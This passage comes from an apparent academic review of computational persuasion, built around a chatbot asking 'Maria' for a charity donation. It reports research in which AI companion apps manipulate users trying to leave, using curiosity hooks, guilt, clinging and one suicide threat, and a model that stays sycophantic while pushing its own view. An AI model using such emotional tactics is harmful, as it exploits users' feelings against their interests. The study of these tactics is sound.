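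The target's mood matters partly because it affects how carefully people think. In research that Guerini and colleagues cite, people examined information less systematically in a good mood than in a bad one. Good feelings also led people to judge information more favourably. A charity with poor accounts would therefore be more likely to persuade Maria when she is cheerful. A chatbot has to guess her mood from what she types, and one-word answers might mean she is bored or just using her phone.

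An AI system can also show emotion, through its wording, a synthetic voice or an animated face. People have only partial control over what they show. André, Bevacqua and colleagues (2010) point out in *Non-verbal Persuasion and Communication in an Affective Agent* that a speaker who slouches from tiredness can look uninterested. An animated agent slouches only if its designers make it slouch, so they can choose its whole manner for its effect on people.

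The feelings a message causes in its target matter in the same way whether a person or a program wrote it. These feelings can also outlast the conversation. If the chatbot gets £2 from Maria by making her feel guilty, she may close the page faster next time.

Researchers disagree about whether the persuader's own feelings should matter. Some think the ideal artificial persuader is neutral and displays whatever emotion works best. Others think having emotions helps a persuader cope with surprises and respond to the target's moves. A programmer can get some of that benefit without deciding whether a machine can feel anything. For example, a number called "frustration" could rise with every refusal and make the program change its approach. It is harder to avoid asking whether the feeling is real if the chatbot tells Maria, "I'd be so sad if you left", because she may stay only if she believes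 it.

### Arousing an emotion or predicting one

Emotions are useful to persuaders because they are connected to goals. Fear signals that something a person cares about is in danger, and it also creates the goal of getting away. Feeling or avoiding an emotion can also be a goal, as when someone does their duty so they won't feel guilty.

*Emotion in persuasion from a persuader's perspective* (Miceli, de Rosis and Poggi, 2011) distinguishes two kinds of strategy based on the connections between emotions and goals. A persuader can *arouse* an emotion and rely on the goal it creates, or *appeal to an expected emotion* by telling the target how they will feel. For example, a charity that wants Maria to donate can show her a photograph of a hungry child to make her feel pity now. It can also tell her "You'll regret it if you don't give", which is a prediction she can consider calmly.

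De Rosis and colleagues argue that an appeal to an expected emotion can be rational. It has the same structure as what Walton calls an argument from consequences, which says that one should not do something if it would plausibly have bad consequences. Here the bad consequence is a feeling. A person who turns down a third coffee because it would keep them awake is reasoning well, and so is a person who visits their grandmother because they would feel guilty if they didn't.

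In Maria's case, the argument runs as follows:

1. If she closes the page without giving, she will feel regret.
2. Regret is unpleasant, and she wants to avoid it.
3. So she should give before closing the page.

The argument's form is sound enough, but the first premise may be false. If Maria is keeping the money for her sister, she might regret giving it away more than keeping it. People also tend to overestimate future regret. In 2004 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues found that commuters who had just missed a train regretted it less than other commuters predicted they would. Maria could also avoid the feeling without donating, by closing the page and thinking about something else. The appeal gives her a reason to manage her own feelings, and that reason is less connected to hungry children than the 85p figure is.

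De Rosis and colleagues are right that such an appeal can be rational, but only if the prediction is accurate and Maria can judge it. The two strategies are also hard to separate. Imagining regret vividly can be unpleasant, so a sentence that predicts the emotion may also arouse it.

An aroused emotion creates a goal without any reasoning about means and ends. De Rosis and colleagues call this step "a-rational" rather than "irrational" because it doesn't go against reason. Their example is the remark "How disgustingly fat you are!", which is meant to cause shame. Shame creates the goal of saving face without reasoning, but the target then has to reason about how to achieve it, perhaps by going on a diet.

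A persuader also has the least control over that step. Miceli and colleagues examine envy and emulation, two closely related emotions. Suppose the chatbot could tell Maria that her sister had given £5. Maria would want to match the gift if this aroused emulation, but if it aroused envy, she might resent her sister's generosity and keep her own money.

### PORTIA and the obstinate friend

PORTIA, a prototype that Irene Mazzotta and colleagues described in 2007, used this theory to persuade people to eat more healthily. It separated reasoning about the target's mind from putting an argument into words, an idea that came from Walton.

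PORTIA used Bayesian networks for its reasoning, which are diagrams of uncertain facts connected by probabilities. De Rosis and colleagues had developed the method for the example of the friend who eats too few vegetables. The program can't observe how much she values her health, but it may have information that she gets regular check-ups. Suppose that 60% of people like her value their health highly, and that these people are three times as likely as the others to get check-ups. Bayes' rule then raises the probability that she values her health highly from 60% to about 82%.

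Other parts of the network represent the rest of the conditions for an intention: that the goal is on her mind, that she believes vegetables serve it, and that she is able to eat them. Each kind of strategy acts on a different part:

| Strategy | Example from the friend's case | What it is meant to change |
|---|---|---|
| Non-emotional | Vegetables strengthen muscles and bones | Her belief that vegetables are good for her |
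| Expected emotion | Think how much more beautiful you might be | Adds the goal of feeling attractive |
| Aroused emotion | You pretend to care about your health | Shame, which creates the goal of saving face |

A network like this lets a program estimate the effect of a message before sending it. In this example, the numbers are invented. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that health is on the friend's mind and a 0.9 chance that each of the other three conditions holds, all independently. If all four hold, she will form the intention with probability 0.8, and otherwise with probability 0.1. The probability of the intention is then:

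0.8 × (0.5 × 0.9³) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.9³) ≈ 0.36

A fact that made her certain that vegetables are healthy would raise this only to 0.38, because she was already almost certain. A remark that raised the chance that she was thinking about health from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise it to 0.56. A program that compared only these numbers would choose to shame her. It would account for the risk that she takes offence only if someone had added that risk to the network.

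To produce text, PORTIA linked its networks to argumentation schemes and worked backwards from the intention to the beliefs and goals that supported it. A persuader also has to decide which steps to state. An appeal to an expected emotion states the important step, so the recipient can dispute it, but a persuader who tries to arouse shame doesn't state that the remark will embarrass the recipient and make them want to save face.

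The 33 messages that de Rosis and colleagues had collected show how people handle the same task. Nearly rational messages came mainly from writers with a scientific background, especially in computer science, while most writers from the humanities used more emotional techniques. The rational messages usually began with the recommendation. Less rational ones tended to prepare the friend first, and some never stated the recommendation at all. One writer proposed a dinner of only fruit and vegetables at her house. Writers also combined several techniques, which the researchers took as a sign that no writer trusted a single technique to be enough. The messages show what people think will persuade an obstinate friend, but the friend was imaginary, so the researchers could not measure whether the messages worked.

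### Fear, regret and sadness

Fear is the emotion that persuasion researchers have studied most. A fear appeal describes a danger and usually recommends a way to avoid it, so it tries to both change a belief and arouse an emotion. In a 2015 review, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people. Fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations relative to comparison groups, which means the typical person who saw the frightening message was more persuaded than about 61% of those who didn't. The appeals worked better when they assured people that they could do what the message recommended, and when they recommended a one-time act, such as getting a vaccination.

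Fear can change what people say they want without getting them to act. In a small experiment in 1965, Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students booklets about tetanus. The more frightening booklet made students keener on vaccination, but they were no more likely to get vaccinated. Some students also received a campus map showing the health centre and a request to plan when they would go. About 28% of them (eight students) went, compared with 3% (one student) of those who had only read a booklet. The map and request had no effect on students who had read neither booklet, so fear may have given students a motive and the plan may have helped them act on it.

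Anticipated regret has better evidence as a predictor of behaviour than as a way to change it. Noel Brewer and colleagues reviewed 81 studies in 2016 and found that expecting to regret not doing something healthy correlated with intending to do it (0.50) and, less strongly, with doing it (0.29). These correlations don't show that mentioning regret changes anyone's behaviour, because people who already care about their health would also expect to regret neglecting it. Ronan O'Carroll and colleagues tested whether asking about regret had an effect on about 60,000 Scottish adults who were due to receive a bowel cancer screening kit. About 57% returned the kit, whether or not they were asked how much they would regret not returning it. The questions were a mild prompt that many people may not have read, but a line from a chatbot at the end of a survey is not much stronger.

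Emotional appeals have a small advantage over appeals to beliefs, on average. *The Influence of Affective and Cognitive Appeals on Persuasion Outcomes* (Ng, See and Cheung, 2025) combined 133 samples from 22 countries, with a total of 29,338 people. Each person received one of the two types of appeal, and the outcomes were attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Emotional appeals did better by 0.105 standard deviations, which puts the typical person who received one ahead of about 54% of those who received an appeal to beliefs.

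The effect varies widely around this average. Ng and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a similar study could lie anywhere from −0.66, which clearly favors facts, to 0.87, which clearly favors emotion. Culture explained some of this variation. In relatively collectivist societies, where people tend to see themselves as part of a group, the advantage of emotional appeals was 0.193. In relatively individualist societies, where the researchers had expected facts to work better, it was −0.033, or practically zero. They suggest that people in collectivist societies more readily take on emotions that others express. However, countries differ in many other ways, and many of the studies came from the United States and other English-speaking countries.

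This result is compatible with the experiments in which removing facts reduced an AI's effect on conspiracy beliefs by about two thirds. In those experiments, the AI tried to change what people thought was true, whereas Ng and colleagues looked at attitudes, intentions and behaviour. They also left out stories, which affect beliefs and emotions at once.

The effect also depends on which emotion a message evokes and who sends it. *When guilt works*, another meta-analysis, found that guilt appeals have a small average effect of 0.19 standard deviations. According to *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), the angrier a message makes people, the less it tends to persuade them (a correlation of −0.23 across 42 results). In the fundraising experiments of *Does sadness sell?* (2025), people judged for-profit organisations less favourably when the organisations told sad stories than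 when they gave facts. Pictures of several sad children also did not increase donations to for-profit campaigns. If the survey company asked Maria for the £2 in its own name, a photograph of a hungry child might make her wonder how the company would benefit.

### Saying goodbye to an AI companion

AI companions are chatbots that companies offer as friends, partners or confidants. Many earn money from advertising, subscriptions or extras, so their companies benefit when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when someone tries to leave.

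People sometimes say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share was over half in the longest conversations on some services. A farewell shows that the person is about to leave, and the chatbot still has time to reply.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and said goodbye. Two researchers classified the replies to the goodbye. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one tactic that they considered emotionally manipulative, and the share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never used one, so a company can evidently build a companion without these tactics. The rates may differ for people with a long history on an app, because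 the simulated user left after a very short chat. Some replies, such as "You're leaving already?", are also things that a friend might say innocently.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave a randomly chosen type of reply, and people could leave or continue for up to ten minutes. A separate experiment showed each of 1,137 people one of the replies and asked how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

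| Reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint: pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer: "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
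| Neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

A single sentence was enough to delay people as they were leaving, and all five tactics kept them longer than a neutral goodbye did. The ratio for fear of missing out looks very large partly because hardly anyone answers "Goodbye and take care", and the extra time was less than a minute and a half.

The reply "I want to say one more thing" delayed people's leaving without giving them an argument for staying. It makes people believe there is something to hear, but gives no reason why it would be worth hearing. People's ratings of their feelings suggest that curiosity explained much of the effect and that enjoyment did not. In a further experiment, people who received this reply expected no more pleasure from continuing than those who received a neutral one. In Miceli's terms, the sentence arouses an emotion, and the emotion creates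 the goal of finding out. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the delay, because people rated their feelings only after the conversation, and those who had stayed may have concluded that they must have been curious.

Anger seems to have made people write more without staying longer. This is consistent with the finding that anger is associated with less persuasion, because the experiment counted messages, including replies such as "Are you threatening me?" The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied. About three quarters of those people repeated that they were leaving, and more than 40% replied politely. Counting messages therefore overstates how many people changed their minds about leaving.

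The most effective tactic, the promise of one more thing, was also among the safest for the company. Clinging or controlling replies made people want to quit the app, but this promise did not, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. In a 2026 talk, De Freitas reported that people who perceived an intent to manipulate them were less likely to stay out of curiosity.

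Guilt explained none of the delay, as the researchers expected, since few people feel obligated to a chatbot after a 15-minute conversation. The fear-of-missing-out tactic had the same effect after five minutes of conversation as after 15. But neither result is strong evidence about people who have talked to the same companion every night for a year. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) argues that chatbots can exploit attachment and guilt by appearing to be invested in the relationship. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) found that all five companion apps they examined had design features meant to increase spending and use at the user's expense.

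*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) reports a diary and interview study of 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed them into continuing conversations and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. Sixteen people are too few to show how common these tactics are or how often they work. Researchers could find out more by randomly varying how companions respond when long-term users say goodbye, but they would have to justify making some users feel guilty for leaving.

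## Choosing a strategy as the conversation unfolds

The companion apps' farewell tactics depend on timing, since "before you go" works only on someone who has just said goodbye. A charity can't time the appeals in a leaflet. Every reader gets the same case, and the charity never learns why most of them throw it away. In a conversation, the chatbot can find out from Maria's replies why she is keeping the £2, but every reply also gives her a chance to object, ask an awkward question or leave.

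A persuader in a conversation therefore goes round a loop:

1. Propose a claim or an act.
2. Observe the reply and classify it, for example as a question, an objection or a refusal.
3. Update the picture of the target.
4. Justify the proposal, adapt it or withdraw it.

A persuader should answer a question, respond to an objection with a reason or a different proposal, and withdraw after a clear refusal, though pushy salespeople treat a refusal as another objection. The meta-reasoning in Guerini and colleagues' taxonomy chooses strategies before the message is sent, but a program in a conversation has to choose again after every reply.

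### When giving information turns into persuading

The right reply also depends on the kind of conversation. In the 1990s, Douglas Walton and the logician Erik Krabbe described six types of dialogue, which differ in their main goal and in the situation that starts them (*Dialogue Types And Argumentative Behaviors*, 2014).

| Type | Starting situation | Goal | A fitting move for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
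| Information-seeking | One party lacks information | Pass it on | Tell Maria how the charity spends its money, including in bad years |
| Inquiry | Nobody has proof yet | Establish what is true | Go through the accounts with her |
| Persuasion | The parties disagree | Settle the disagreement by argument | Argue that most of the money reaches children |
| Deliberation | Someone faces a practical choice | Decide what to do | Compare the charity's needs with her sister's |
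| Negotiation | The parties' interests conflict | Reach a deal | Offer to match her £2 |
| Eristic (quarrel) | The parties are hostile | Bring the grievance into the open | Apologise and stop asking |

The 85p figure would fit several of these, but Maria should treat it differently in each. If she is arguing with the chatbot, she can expect it to pick its best facts and allow for that, whereas she expects a fair answer if she has only asked how the charity spends its money.

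Walton calls a change from one type of dialogue to another a dialectical shift. Suppose the chatbot answers her question with the 85p figure, adds that £2 buys a school breakfast, and asks whether she would like to pay for one. Each sentence follows naturally from the one before, but the chatbot has moved from informing her to persuading her, and she may still trust it as a neutral source. It could make the shift clear by telling her that it has answered her question and is now going to ask for a donation.

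A conversation can influence someone even when nobody has planned to persuade them. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in the UK to rate feminism on a scale from 0 ("not gone far enough") to 10 ("gone too far"). Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. The researchers told one version of the model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough and another to maintain that it had gone too far. They gave a third no position and told none of the three to persuade.

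Compared with the control group, the first version moved people 0.96 points towards its position and the second moved them 0.38 points towards its own. The version without a position moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". The model may have picked up a leaning in training, or it may have had more good arguments for that side.

Frantzi and colleagues also distinguished persuading people from giving in to them, which researchers call *sycophancy*. They counted a conversation as sycophantic if the model reinforced the person's opinion and avoided any real challenge to it, for instance by softening every disagreement. 98% of conversations with the neutral version were sycophantic, as were 87% with each of the other versions. Sycophancy was associated with enjoying the conversation, feeling that the AI agreed, and finding it persuasive, but it had no detectable link to how much people's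 opinions changed.

That seems to conflict with the quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which an AI adviser that flattered people succeeded more often. But fewer than one in ten of the spoken conversations lacked sycophancy, which leaves little to compare, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of nearly half a point, more than the whole effect of the "too far" version. The study does show that a model can be agreeable in manner while pushing its own position.

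### What resistance calls for

*RESPER* (2021) identifies seven ways people resist persuasion in real conversations, including some about donating to charity. They attack the source, argue back, ask for more information, state a personal preference, plead their own difficulties, stall, or flatly refuse.

These categories describe what a target says, but the best response depends on why they say it. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, distinguish four causes of resistance, drawing on older research in psychology:

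| Cause | In Maria's case | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Firm belief | She is sure that charities waste money | Evidence |
| Threat to identity | She prides herself on looking after her own family first | A way to agree without giving up that view of herself |
| Wish for autonomy | She dislikes being pushed, however good the reasons | Less pressure and a real choice |
| Ambivalence | She wants to help both the children and her sister | Help in working out what matters more to her |

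If Maria says "I'd rather not", any of the four could be the cause. Another fact about spending might persuade her in the first case and annoy her in the third, so the safest next move is often to ask what is putting her off.

Liu and colleagues built these causes into PersuArena, a simulation in which one language model tries to persuade another. The simulated target becomes more resistant when the persuader gives orders or repeats itself. If the persuader uses the same strategy more than twice without progress, the target becomes permanently resistant to that strategy. The target also loses trust faster than it gains it. These general tendencies come from experiments on people, but the researchers chose the exact rules themselves, including the limit of two uses.

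### Planning moves before language models

Before language models, programs could hardly understand typed objections, so designers had users choose their replies from a menu. Hunter's *Computational Persuasion with Applications in Behaviour Change* (2016) gives a sample conversation about exercise. The program suggests a class, and the user picks the reply that classes are boring. It suggests indoor climbing, and the user replies that it is too expensive. The program then asks whether the user works, learns that they don't, and mentions a free climbing course for people registered as unemployed. The user agrees to try it. The question about work is not itself persuasive, but the program needed the answer to select the free course.

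Hunter's program would keep a model of the user's beliefs and preferences, with a probability for each. At every step it would weigh the chance of persuading the user against the risk that they leave:

P(success) = P(stays to the end) × P(persuaded, if they stay)

Suppose argument A takes three messages and would persuade Maria with probability 0.5 if she read them all, while argument B takes one message and would persuade her with probability 0.4. If she has a 20% chance of leaving before reading each message, B is better, because it succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and A with probability 0.8³ × 0.5 ≈ 0.26. If the chance of leaving is only 5%, A is better, at 0.43 to 0.38. A program should therefore favor shorter arguments with a tired person, who is more likely to leave, and can use longer, more persuasive ones with a curious person.

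Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, tested a system of this kind on the topic of British university fees. They collected 146 arguments and recorded which ones attacked which. Separate groups of people reported how far they believed each argument, what concerns it touched (such as fairness or student debt), and which concerns mattered most. The system predicted a new user's priorities from a short personality test and some personal details. It then used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations of the conversation and favours the moves that tend to turn out well.

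The tailored system talked to 126 people, and a version that chose counterarguments at random talked to 119. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average change in belief was 0.16 with the tailored system and 0.14 with the random one. About 52% of people moved towards the tailored system's position, compared with 49% for the random one, but slightly more people also moved away from the tailored system's position. Only the tailored system produced a statistically significant change, and the researchers concluded that it was better. That conclusion is too strong, because a significant result in one group and not the other doesn't show that the groups differ.

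In 104 of its 126 conversations, the tailored system answered every objection the person chose. These would be wins under standard formal theories of argument, but more than a third of those 104 people ended up further from the system's position, so leaving someone without a reply is a poor measure of persuasion.

### Tracking what the target wants and believes

A language model can read Maria's objections in her own words, but it still has to infer the reasons for them. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, built an agent that does this at every turn. It works backwards through the belief-desire-intention model, inferring the person's desire from what they said, and then the beliefs behind it, before choosing a strategy.

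"Desire" here means willingness to accept the proposal, scored −1 (unwilling), 0 (hesitant) or 1 (willing). Beliefs are short statements for or against the proposal. The agent chooses among nine techniques in three groups:

| Group | Techniques | Share of moves in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-emotional | Reassuring, reflecting the target's feelings, telling a personal story | 34% |
| Cognitive | Stating a view, strengthening a view, reasoning, giving examples, supplying information | 61% |
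| Interactive | Asking an open question about the target's concerns | 5% |

The "cognitive" group is less rational than its name suggests, because it includes stating a view, which need not involve giving a reason. This is the most common technique in the whole dataset, at 30% of moves.

The dataset contains 504 conversations. A language model labelled them first, and people then checked and corrected the labels. Ma and colleagues kept 100 conversations for testing and used the other 404 as a library of past cases. For each new turn, the agent looks up similar cases and combines what happened in them with the language model's own judgement. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, improved a great deal with this help:

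| Correct predictions | Desire | Beliefs | Next strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 50% | 39% | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B with past cases | 73% | 55% | 40% |
| GPT-5 alone | 72% | 22% | 23% |

The belief scores include half marks for getting only the direction right. A strategy counts as "correct" if it matches what the persuader in the dataset did next, whether or not it worked. If the test conversations have the same mix of techniques as the rest, a program that always predicted "stating a view" would score about 30%, ahead of GPT-5. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning the persuaders' habits, such as hardly ever asking a question.

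In a live test, six volunteers talked to the agent and to GPT-5 about topics they had chosen. Five graduate students compared the replies and judged the agent more persuasive 43% of the time and GPT-5 more persuasive 26% of the time, with the rest tied. These ratings don't measure whether the volunteers changed their minds.

In *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026) propose that an AI's persuasive behaviour depends on what it knows about itself (its role and personality), the user, and the context, including the subject under discussion. The user's attitudes towards the agent and its message then determine the effect of that behaviour. Because designers can't fully dictate what a language model will say, the proposal is to control what it knows.

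In a first test, 113 people discussed fitness, nutrition and investment choices with a GPT-4-based agent. Giving the agent knowledge of the user or the context made people follow its recommendations more. Giving it a more assertive, outgoing personality had no detectable effect, though the study may have been too small to find one. Without context knowledge, the agent sometimes made up recommendations, so withholding information to make an AI less persuasive could also make it less accurate. The test did not systematically measure the agent's strategies, so it's unclear which ones the extra knowledge made possible.

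### Six turns with Maria

In this invented exchange, the chatbot goes round the loop six times:

| Turn | What the chatbot does | Strategy | Aimed at | How Maria responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for £2 for school breakfasts | Simple request | Act | Objects that charities waste money |
| 2 | Asks what gave her that impression | Open question | Belief (finding out which one) | Mentions that office costs doubled |
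| 3 | Explains that the charity paid two years' rent at once, and gives the 85p figure | Supplying information | Belief | Accepts this, but says her sister is short of money |
| 4 | Agrees that her sister may need it more, and says a gift can wait | Reassurance, with a free choice | Act | Says she would like to give, but not this week |
| 5 | Suggests choosing a day after payday | If-then plan | Act | Says she'll think about it |
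| 6 | Leaves a link and says goodbye | Withdrawal | Act, at a later date | Closes the page |

The important decision comes at turn 4, when the chatbot gives up the chance of £2 today for a better chance of £2 later instead of offering another fact. At turn 6, it stops asking without knowing whether this has worked.

### Where choosing turn by turn fails

"I'll think about it" could be a plan or a polite refusal. Ma and colleagues' labelling rules count an expression of uncertainty as negative, so this reply would probably score −1, the same as Maria's opening objection. Their agent misjudged desire on about 27% of turns. If its mistakes were independent, it would read six replies in a row correctly only about 15% of the time. Asking people how persuasive they find the chatbot may not help much either, because people in the voice study gave about equal persuasiveness ratings to versions that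 had changed opinions by different amounts.

A model can practise persuasion inexpensively on simulated people, but they may not behave like real ones. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to persuade a simulated target, and it won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios. On a smaller set of scenarios, its success rate ranged from 45% to 75% depending on which language model played the target. If changing the target model makes that much difference, the results are weak evidence of how often the persuader would succeed with real people.

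Some strategies also take time to work. If Maria gives her £2, she will do it after payday, and the chatbot may never connect the donation with turn 4. Her answer at turn 2 brought her no closer to giving, but it made the explanation at turn 3 possible. Judging each message by the next reply would undervalue the question that drew out her answer. It would also overvalue the messages companion apps send to stop users leaving, which kept people talking a little longer but made them keener to quit the app.

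Judging only the final outcome has the opposite problem, because it doesn't identify which message helped. Liu and colleagues' solution was to question the simulated target privately after each reply. They asked whether the persuader understood its worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether it felt more open to the proposal. For each question, they subtracted the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes", and averaged the results to get a score B between −1 and 1. The reward for turn t was:

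rₜ = (Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2

A message that raised the score from −0.6 to 0.2 would receive a reward of 0.4. Training also credited each message with later score changes, so a useful question could receive some reward from the answer it made possible.

When the researchers trained a model on these rewards alone, it won full agreement in only 19% of scenarios. In another 38%, the target was mostly convinced but wanted to check something first. The model had learned to make targets more receptive without getting them to commit. It did much better when the researchers also rewarded the final decision. But the method requires the target's private answers after every message. If the chatbot asked Maria three such questions each time, she would probably leave before it made its request.

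## Labelling strategies in real conversations

To find out which appeals a charity's chatbot uses, and whether people who read them give more, a researcher has to read the transcripts and assign labels such as "reassurance" or "evidence". The labels are worth analysing only if a second person using the same definitions would assign mostly the same ones.

### From a list to a measuring tool

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion for Good*, collected donation conversations much like Maria's. They paired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly chose one person in each pair to persuade the other, the target, to give some of their pay to Save the Children. The target knew only that they would be talking about a charity. Afterwards, both people privately entered an amount to donate. The collection, PersuasionForGood, contains 1,017 conversations,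 and 545 of the targets donated. The story that Shi and colleagues' chatbot told about the brother and the birthday presents came from this collection.

Researchers labelling such a collection first choose how much text each label will cover. Jones and colleagues labelled whole conversations with their 14 categories, which is quick but loses the order of events. Labelling each turn (everything one person writes before the other replies) keeps the order. But a turn can hold several strategies, as when the chatbot gives Maria the 85p figure and asks for £2 in the same message. Wang and colleagues found that half the turns in their conversations contained more than two sentences with different meanings, so they labelled each sentence separately.

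The next step is to write definitions. Wang and colleagues drew on theories of persuasion and a reading of ten conversations, and settled on ten strategies. Seven are appeals:

- logic
- emotion
- the charity's credibility
- a small first request (foot-in-the-door)
- the persuader's own promise to donate
- a personal story
- information about how to donate

The other three are questions about whether the target has heard of the charity, what they think of it, and whether they have donated before or have children. Sentences such as greetings get no strategy label.

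Four research assistants then tested the definitions by labelling the same ten conversations separately, discussing their disagreements and revising the scheme. After two more rounds, on five further conversations, their agreement was above 0.70 for every category, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of labellers. They then divided up the remaining conversations. They labelled 300 in total, containing 4,313 sentences. About 40% of the sentences had no strategy, and the most common strategy, the credibility appeal, accounted for 18%.

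If labellers keep confusing two labels, researchers can sharpen the definitions or merge the labels. Once people agree well enough, a program can label the rest. Wang and colleagues trained a small neural network on the 300 conversations, and its labels matched the human ones 74.8% of the time. Always using the label "no strategy" would have matched 40% of the time. The network often labelled personal stories as emotional appeals, and small requests as logical appeals. The second confusion is understandable, because a small request can also give a reason, as in "Even five cents can help save children's life".

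Today's language models can label transcripts from written definitions, without this training. Researchers still have to compare the results with human labels, because a model can apply a bad definition consistently across a large dataset.

PersuasionForGood has another limitation, which better labelling cannot fix, because Wang and colleagues gave the persuaders tips on strategies, with example sentences. The transcripts therefore show how people use strategies from a list, and are a poor guide to which strategies they would have thought of themselves.

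### Measuring agreement with kappa

Suppose two people read 100 lines from the charity's chatbot and mark whether each one is an emotional appeal. Both say yes to 20 lines and no to 60, so they agree on 80% of the lines. Of the other 20, each person says yes to ten that the other rejects.

Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Each person says yes to 30% of the lines. If they were assigning labels at random at that rate, they would both say yes to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the lines and both say no to 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so they would agree on 58%. Kappa is the improvement over chance that they achieved, divided by the largest improvement possible:

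κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

The correction matters most for rare strategies. Suppose the same two people look for guilt appeals in 100 lines. They both say yes to one line and no to 95, and each says yes to two lines that the other rejects. They agree on 96% of the lines, but on only one of the five that either person labelled as a guilt appeal. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.03² + 0.97² ≈ 94% of the lines, so kappa is only about 0.31.

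In 1977, Richard Landis and Gary Koch published a widely used scale that calls kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". They admitted that the boundaries were arbitrary. Kappa also measures consistency, not accuracy. Two assistants who trained together may share a mistaken idea of what guilt looks like, and two language models trained on much the same text may make the same labelling errors.

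### Four schemes compared

In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026), three language models relabelled all 1,017 PersuasionForGood conversations using 41 strategies. Most of the strategies came from Cialdini's principles and Marwell and Schmitt's techniques. The researchers started with 45 candidates and merged those that were hard to tell apart in a trial.

Recent audits of AI models have used a list of 40 persuasion techniques that Yi Zeng and colleagues published in 2024. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) used it in *Spontaneous Persuasion* to label AI replies to everyday questions. They describe the list as having 15 families, including ones that cover information (evidence and logic), appraisal (such as encouragement), emotion, threats, deception and social sabotage.

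The longest of the four schemes comes from business negotiation. *The Influence Codebook* (Kazemitabar, Bayat and colleagues, 2025) describes 47 tactics drawn from earlier research and from eight online meetings. In each meeting, three business students had an hour to agree on how a fictional company should handle a crisis.

| Scheme | Labels | Basis | Unit | Agreement | Main division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
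| PersuasionForGood (Wang and colleagues) | 10 | Theory and ten conversations | Sentence | Alpha above 0.70, four people | Appeals and questions |
| 40-technique list, as used by Poungpeth and colleagues | 40 in 15 families | Earlier research | Turn, up to three labels | Kappa 0.60 or 0.85, two people | What the technique draws on |
| 41-label scheme (Petrova and colleagues) | 41 in 11 categories | Cialdini, Marwell and Schmitt, and later work | Turn, one label | Kappa 0.38–0.54, three AI models | Type of appeal |
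| Influence Codebook (Kazemitabar and colleagues) | 47 in four themes | Earlier research and eight meetings | Each use of a tactic | None reported | Relational, emotional, cognitive or mixed |

The 40-technique list has two kappas, averaged in different ways. The lower one gives every technique equal weight, so disagreements about rare techniques pull it down. The higher one pools all the decisions, so common techniques affect it most. The agreement figures in the table also aren't directly comparable, because choosing among ten labels is easier than choosing among 41, and agreement between people is different from agreement between AI models.

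None of the four schemes distinguishes belief-changing from action-changing appeals. In PersuasionForGood, Wang and colleagues classify a "proposition of donation" as a non-persuasive part of the task. Someone using their scheme would probably label the 85p figure a credibility appeal, but would give "Would you like to give £2?" no strategy, although the whole conversation leads up to that request. Petrova and colleagues do have a "call to action" category, which covers about 6% of the persuaders' turns.

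A researcher could recover part of the distinction between belief and action by sorting the labels afterwards. Credibility appeals mostly aim at belief, and instructions for donating mostly aim at action. Emotional appeals and stories could aim at either, so someone would have to reread those lines.

### Which strategies went with donations

Petrova and colleagues gave each language model the definitions, the turn to be labelled and up to five earlier turns. Each model chose a category and then a strategy within it. The main labeller was Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba. Two other open models, Mistral-Small and Phi-4, repeated the labelling as a check.

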